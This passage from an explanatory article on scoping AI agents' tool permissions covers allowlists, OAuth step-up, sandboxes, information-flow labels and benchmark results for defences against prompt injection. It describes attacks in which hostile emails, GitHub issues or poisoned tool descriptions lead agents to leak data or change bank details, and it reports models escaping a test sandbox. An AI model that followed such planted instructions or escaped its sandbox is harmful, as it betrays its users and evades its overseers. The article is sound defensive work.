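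The service that holds the data can enforce the user's rights and the scopes. It usually doesn't know what the user asked for, so the host or a gateway has to enforce the task's policy. That policy should be based only on the user's request and approved tool definitions, because a poisoned description could otherwise make it too permissive.

### Enabling tools one by one

The simplest limit is a list of enabled tools. Microsoft recommends turning off "Allow all" on MCP connections and enabling only the tools an agent needs. If the supplier of the checking service later adds a tool for downloading customer files, the agent can't use it until someone enables it. To prevent shadowing, the host should also keep the definitions of disabled tools out of the model's context.

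Few users seem to turn on such lists when they are off by default. According to the March post from Model Context Protocol, about 17% of users enable GitHub's read-only mode, which stops the agent from changing anything.

Limiting which tools an agent may use gives little control if each tool does many things. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes an accounts team of five agents and splits its bank tool into four functions. One agent can approve payments and another can make them, so an attacker who takes over only one of the two can't complete a payment.

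### Scopes that start small

Model Context Protocol recommends starting with a few low-risk OAuth scopes and requesting more when the agent first needs them. This is called step-up authorization:

1. The client signs in with a scope that only allows it to look up suppliers.
2. The agent tries to correct a supplier's address, and the server refuses.
3. The refusal names the missing scope.
4. The client requests a new token with the old scopes and the new one, and the user can be asked to consent.
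5. If the authorization server issues the token, the client tries the call again.

The refusal in step 3 might look like this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="suppliers:write"
```

A step-up request gives the user a chance to notice that a task that began as a simple question now involves making a change. But the request shows the permission the agent needs, not the text that led the agent to need it, so a user may approve a step-up that an attacker caused.

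The guidance is less strict about the first request. If the server doesn't name any scopes when the client first connects, the client should request every scope in the server's `scopes_supported` list. In the Model Context Protocol, this list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic functions, but the protocol's security guidance describes publishing every possible scope there as a common mistake. The same guidance describes an attack in which a thief steals a token that is powerful because the server listed every scope and the client requested them all. A client can end up with such a token by following the rule for first requests.

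Model Context Protocol recommends the fallback because a general-purpose client doesn't know which of an unfamiliar server's scopes it needs. The authorization server and the user can then decide what to grant. But the user's consent screen may list dozens of permissions, and according to the protocol's guidance, users abandon such screens. The fallback isn't required, so a company that knows its servers can configure a shorter list. An authorization server can also grant less than the client requested.

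Tokens also tend to gain permissions over time. Each step-up request includes the scopes the client asked for before, so that the client doesn't lose them, and the procedure has no step for giving a scope back when a task ends. An agent that needed to edit one address in March may still be able to edit addresses in June. Short-lived grants, or a new sign-in for each sensitive task, would prevent this, but users would see more consent screens.

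### Limits on arguments and destinations

A scope for sending email usually covers any recipient, and a scope for payments any payee. A task policy can be more precise. A policy for the Harlow Paper question might look like this, in a simplified format:

```json
{
  "allow": [
    { "tool": "get_supplier",
      "arguments": { "name": "Harlow Paper" } },
    { "tool": "check_bank_details",
      "arguments": { "name": "Harlow Paper",
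                     "account": "value returned by get_supplier" } }
  ],
  "otherwise": "refuse"
}
```

The host would refuse a call with any argument that the policy doesn't list. In Microsoft's scenario, it would refuse the call that carried the invoice summary in an extra parameter, even if the supplier had added that parameter to the tool's schema. Exact values matter because, if the policy accepted any text as the supplier's name, a misled agent could put the invoice summary in that field.

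Some arguments, such as the body of an email, have to be free text. For these, Microsoft suggests data-loss prevention software, which inspects a call's arguments and blocks sensitive data from leaving. This is a useful second check, but it can miss data that an agent has paraphrased or encoded.

A fixed list of destinations can stop legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a list of known payees with AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent tasks in simulated accounts and plants an attacker's instructions in the data its tools return. Both models tested completed 80% of the harmless tasks with the list, down from 100% without it, because the list blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. The test was small, and neither model followed the attacker's instructions even without the list. But companies regularly take on new suppliers, so they need a quick and well-checked way to add them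 to the list.

### Sandboxes and network rules

Limits on tool calls don't control what a local server's own code does. Model Context Protocol therefore recommends starting local servers in a sandbox with little access to files or the network. The user can then grant more access, such as to one folder.

Network rules can stop a server from contacting an unknown machine, but they can't separate harmful traffic from legitimate traffic on a permitted route. The hostile version of postmark-mcp only added a hidden recipient to emails it was supposed to send through Postmark. A rule allowing the server to contact only Postmark would probably not have stopped it.

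*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) gives a related reason why fixed lists of permitted addresses work badly. Fetching a public web page is normally harmless, but an agent can put confidential data in the address it requests, where the site's owner can read it. A list that permits the site allows such leaks, and one that blocks it also stops harmless requests. *Flowsh* therefore treats every web request as a way to send data, even one that only reads a page.

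A sandbox can also have flaws. Alhindi cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the program that provided their only connection to the outside. His system uses seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers have mathematically proved that it enforces its access rules in certain configurations. The prototype shows how such a system could work, but the proofs don't fully cover it because it doesn't run in one of those configurations. No sandbox on the user's side can limit what a remote server's operator does with data after receiving it.

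### Human confirmation and least agency

Some actions should require a person's approval even when the agent has permission to take them. Microsoft recommends human approval for high-impact actions, such as accessing financial data, sharing outside the company and changing accounts. Requiring approval for everything wouldn't work, because people approve routine prompts too readily. Approval is more likely to work if the other limits handle ordinary calls and the prompt shows the exact recipient, amount or file.

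Microsoft sums up this advice as "least agency, not just least privilege". Least privilege limits what an agent can reach, while least agency limits how much it can do without a person's decision. An agent that pays suppliers needs permission to make payments, so least privilege can't remove that permission. With full autonomy, the agent could use that permission alone to pay forty false invoices overnight. Under least agency, it might prepare the payments for a person to release.

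Least privilege and least agency overlap in practice. Microsoft's measures for least agency include turning off access to all tools, which also limits privilege. Another measure is to record an agent's normal behaviour and raise an alert when it contacts a new address, sends unusual parameters or makes unusual queries. An alert may come too late to stop the first leak, but it can shorten an attack that would otherwise continue for weeks.

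### Dangerous combinations

A permission that is safe by itself can become dangerous when the agent gains another. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker can place instructions in the untrusted content that cause the agent to send out the private data.

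Willison's example is an attack on GitHub's MCP server. Anyone can file an issue (a problem report) in a public software project, so an attacker could file one containing hidden instructions. An agent that read it could then copy material from the user's private projects into a public pull request (a proposed code change). In this case, one server provided all three capabilities. Users can also combine the three accidentally by adding a calendar server to an agent that already has access to their files and the web.

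The limit therefore has to apply to the session, meaning one run of the agent with everything it has read and every tool it can use. The March post from Model Context Protocol gives the example of a tool for searching email, whose risk depends on what else the agent can do. A host can apply such a limit by tracking what has happened so far in the session. For example, once the agent has read private data, the host could block tools that reach outside systems or ask for approval before each use. It could use tool annotations to help classify the tools, but only if it trusts the servers that wrote them.

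Dividing work among several agents doesn't necessarily remove the danger. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", a single agent shouldn't combine all three of these: exposure to untrusted input, access to private data, and the power to change something or send data out. Every agent in Alhindi's accounts team followed this rule, but they passed text to one another, so a hostile email could influence agents that could see private records and act on them.

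Alhindi tested this with an email that appeared to come from a real supplier and asked any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs, the hostile request reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and that agent changed the account seven times. No money went to the attacker during the test, but later payments to the supplier would have. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read email with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, no part of the request reached any agent. This fix is simple and strong when the work needs only a few fixed fields, but it doesn't suit an agent that has to understand whole messages.

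### Rules that track where data came from

Information-flow control labels data by its source and keeps the labels attached as the agent uses the data. This is more precise than blocking every tool that can send data out once an agent has read private data, which would stop a lot of useful work.

In Flowsh, a system for controlling the commands that an agent runs on a computer, each piece of data has two labels. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other lists who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was. Only people on both lists of readers may read it:

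{Ana, Ben, Caro} ∩ {Ben, Caro, Dev} = {Ben, Caro}

The policy that Kim and colleagues tested lets data leave if everything that influenced the command came from trusted sources, or if the recipient is allowed to read the data. Otherwise, Flowsh blocks the request or prompts the user. It also stores the labels with files, so hostile text that the agent saves is still untrusted when the agent opens the file later.

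This policy leaves a gap for tool poisoning because Kim and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. In the invoice scenario, a poisoned description wouldn't make the session untrusted, so if the agent had read nothing else untrusted, the policy would let it send the invoices to the outside service. A host could close the gap by treating descriptions from outside suppliers as untrusted, or by always requiring the recipient to be an authorised reader.

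The researchers compared Flowsh with three ordinary sandboxes on 17 office tasks, running each task three times with GPT-6.2 Sol. They also ran 19 attacks, and assumed that the attacker fully controlled the model's output once it had read the hostile text. The results without any human approval were:

| Set-up | Harmless office tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 94.1% | 100% |
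| Standard sandbox, based on Claude Code's settings | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox, with almost no network access | 47.1% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0% |

Flowsh stopped every attack but completed fewer tasks than the standard sandbox. The difference came from tasks that combined private data with untrusted content, which are two parts of the lethal trifecta. Flowsh completed only 6 of 27 runs of these tasks, but all 24 runs of the others.

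Adding human approval raised Flowsh's completion rate to 88.2%, with 1.2 approval requests per completed task. The lax sandbox needed 6.7 when it asked about every action it couldn't guarantee was safe. In 39 of 45 attacks, Flowsh's first request concerned the attack itself, so the user wouldn't already be tired of answering prompts. These results assume a perfect reviewer who rejects every attack, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

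Labels can also spread until they are useless. A language model mixes everything in its context, so a cautious system has to assume that each new sentence depends on all of it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label. It recommends using labels in addition to least privilege, which keeps unneeded data out of the context.

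### Experiments with enforced policies

Each task needs its own policy, and people can't write one by hand for every request. In two recent systems, a language model writes the policy.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model read the user's request and list the permitted tools and arguments. Ordinary software then checks every call against the list. As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new policy, and a program called a solver compares the two. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

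A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent requires approval for any policy change that would allow something the old policy refused. If an agent learns that a message should go to Alice, for example, Progent could automatically limit the messaging tool to her. Adding a tool for sending email would require approval, even if hostile text had led the model to treat it as necessary for the task.

Progent also supports fixed company-wide rules that task policies can't override. It doesn't fully implement the three-part rule, because a call that the fixed rules explicitly allow skips the check against the task's policy. A company should therefore use the fixed rules mainly to forbid actions.

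Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, has a model write one plan per task, before the agent reads any outside content. The plan lists the tools, some of the arguments and the order of the steps. Shavit applied the plans to recorded AgentDojo runs and measured each part separately:

| What the host enforces | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks with at least one flagged call |
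|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | None |
| The list of tools | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 3.3% | 40.4% |

The list of tools provided most of the protection and interfered least with legitimate work. Enforcing the order of steps stopped few additional attacks and often blocked legitimate work, because agents can sensibly do the steps in a different order. Shavit also tried letting the agent look up the user's own data without a check, since an attacker gains nothing until the agent changes something or sends data out. Combined with limits on tools and arguments, this exemption reduced the share of harmless tasks blocked outright from 16.2% to 8.8%, while attack success at the harmful step stayed at 4.3%.

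A second model can review the flagged calls. In Shavit's test, the reviewing model received the request and the plan but not the tool results, which might contain hostile text. With the same limits and free lookups, the review cut the share of harmless tasks with a flag from 27.6% to 21.1% and didn't release any of the 226 harmful calls. Each review took about 3.6 seconds.

The four main experiments used different attacks and counted completed tasks differently, so the table is better for seeing each system's drawbacks than for ranking the systems.

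| Study | Who writes the policy | Attack success without and with it | Effect on harmless tasks | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues (Progent) | A model, with updates | 39.9% to 1.0% | Little change in completion | 6% of policy updates need approval |
| Shavit | A model, once per task | 45.7% to 3.3% | 40.4% flagged | 3.6 seconds per task, then microseconds per call |
| Alhindi | The researcher, from the benchmark's own solutions | 48% to 7% | Completion fell from 68% to 58% | Not measured |
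| Kim and colleagues (Flowsh) | The researchers, through labels and rules | 100% to 0% | Completion fell from 94.1% to 58.8% | No approvals in this set-up |

Progent's result came from a set-up that automatically approved every policy expansion, to imitate a careless user, so it doesn't test the guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval. When a person reviewed each policy, no attacks succeeded. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools, so the model that wrote the policy permitted them.

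Alhindi's policies were close to ideal because he took them from the correct solution to each task. The fall in completed tasks was too small to be statistically significant with only 37 tasks. Shavit's figures come from recordings, so they can't show whether a blocked agent would have found another way to finish the task or carry out the attack.

The starting rates for the three AgentDojo studies also come from older or weaker models. When Shavit tried the same kind of attack on GPT-5.2 without any defence, the attack failed in all 20 runs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) found that every model it tested resisted all 105 attacks in one part of AgentDojo, even with no policy enforced. For a current model facing these well-known attacks, a policy may have drawbacks and no measurable benefit.

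The policies are still needed, because attackers can write new attacks. Attacks generated by the benchmark *AutoDojo* (2026) succeeded 8.2% of the time against the recent model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, despite a filter that had stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The filter had also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

Tests that assume the model has already failed are the most useful for long-term planning. When Alhindi replaced the model with a script that carried out the attacker's instructions, the limits stopped 181 of 248 attacks (73%). That figure depends only on which functions each task needs, so a better model wouldn't change it.

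### Where scoping fails

All 67 attacks that got past Alhindi's limits used only functions that the user's task required. In the tests with a real model, about half of the successful attacks sent money to the attacker through the payment function, which the agent needed to pay a bill. A limit on payees could have stopped these attacks, but others are harder to stop.

Suppose the analyst asks the agent to answer suppliers' emails. An attacker controls one supplier's account and uses it to ask when the company will pay its other suppliers. The agent has to read company records to answer payment questions, and the supplier is an approved recipient. The task's policy allows both the read and the reply, so neither an allowlist nor a narrow scope would prevent the leak. A rule that tracks data could catch it, but might also require approval for many legitimate replies. Shi and colleagues exclude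 attacks that stay within a task's permissions, such as persuading an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options.

A scope's meaning can also change. Suppose a file service's `files:read` scope covers a user's documents when the user consents, and the service later extends it to deleted files and chat attachments. The token and the name on the consent screen stay the same, so comparing them with earlier copies won't expose the change. Model Context Protocol's guidance calls for versioning when a scope's meaning changes. If the service gives the wider permission a new name, such as `files:read:v2`, old tokens don't include it and the user has to consent again. Versioning depends on the service's honesty and care, because the client can't independently check what a scope covers.

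Policies can also contain errors. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on hand-written rules being correct and complete, and that hostile tool results could lead its update process to loosen the limits. The solver can determine that a new policy permits more, but not whether the task needs the extra permissions.

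Open-ended tasks are the hardest to scope. A request to check one supplier specifies the data and implies the tools, while a request to "sort out the overdue accounts" could require almost anything. In Shavit's test, the model's plan omitted a necessary tool for at least 15% of harmless tasks, even though AgentDojo's tasks are fairly well defined. Vague requests also make attacks easier. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, *AutoDojo*'s attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time for the most open-ended requests, 23.2% for less open-ended ones and 13.9% for fully specified ones.

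Users can help by splitting a vague request into smaller ones, each with its own narrow policy. If the work must stay open-ended, removing one part of the lethal trifecta is safer than trying to predict every tool the agent will need. In the Flowsh tests, the agent completed every task that combined untrusted content with public data, without any approval requests. An agent researching new suppliers could therefore read widely on the web, as long as it had no access to the company's invoices.
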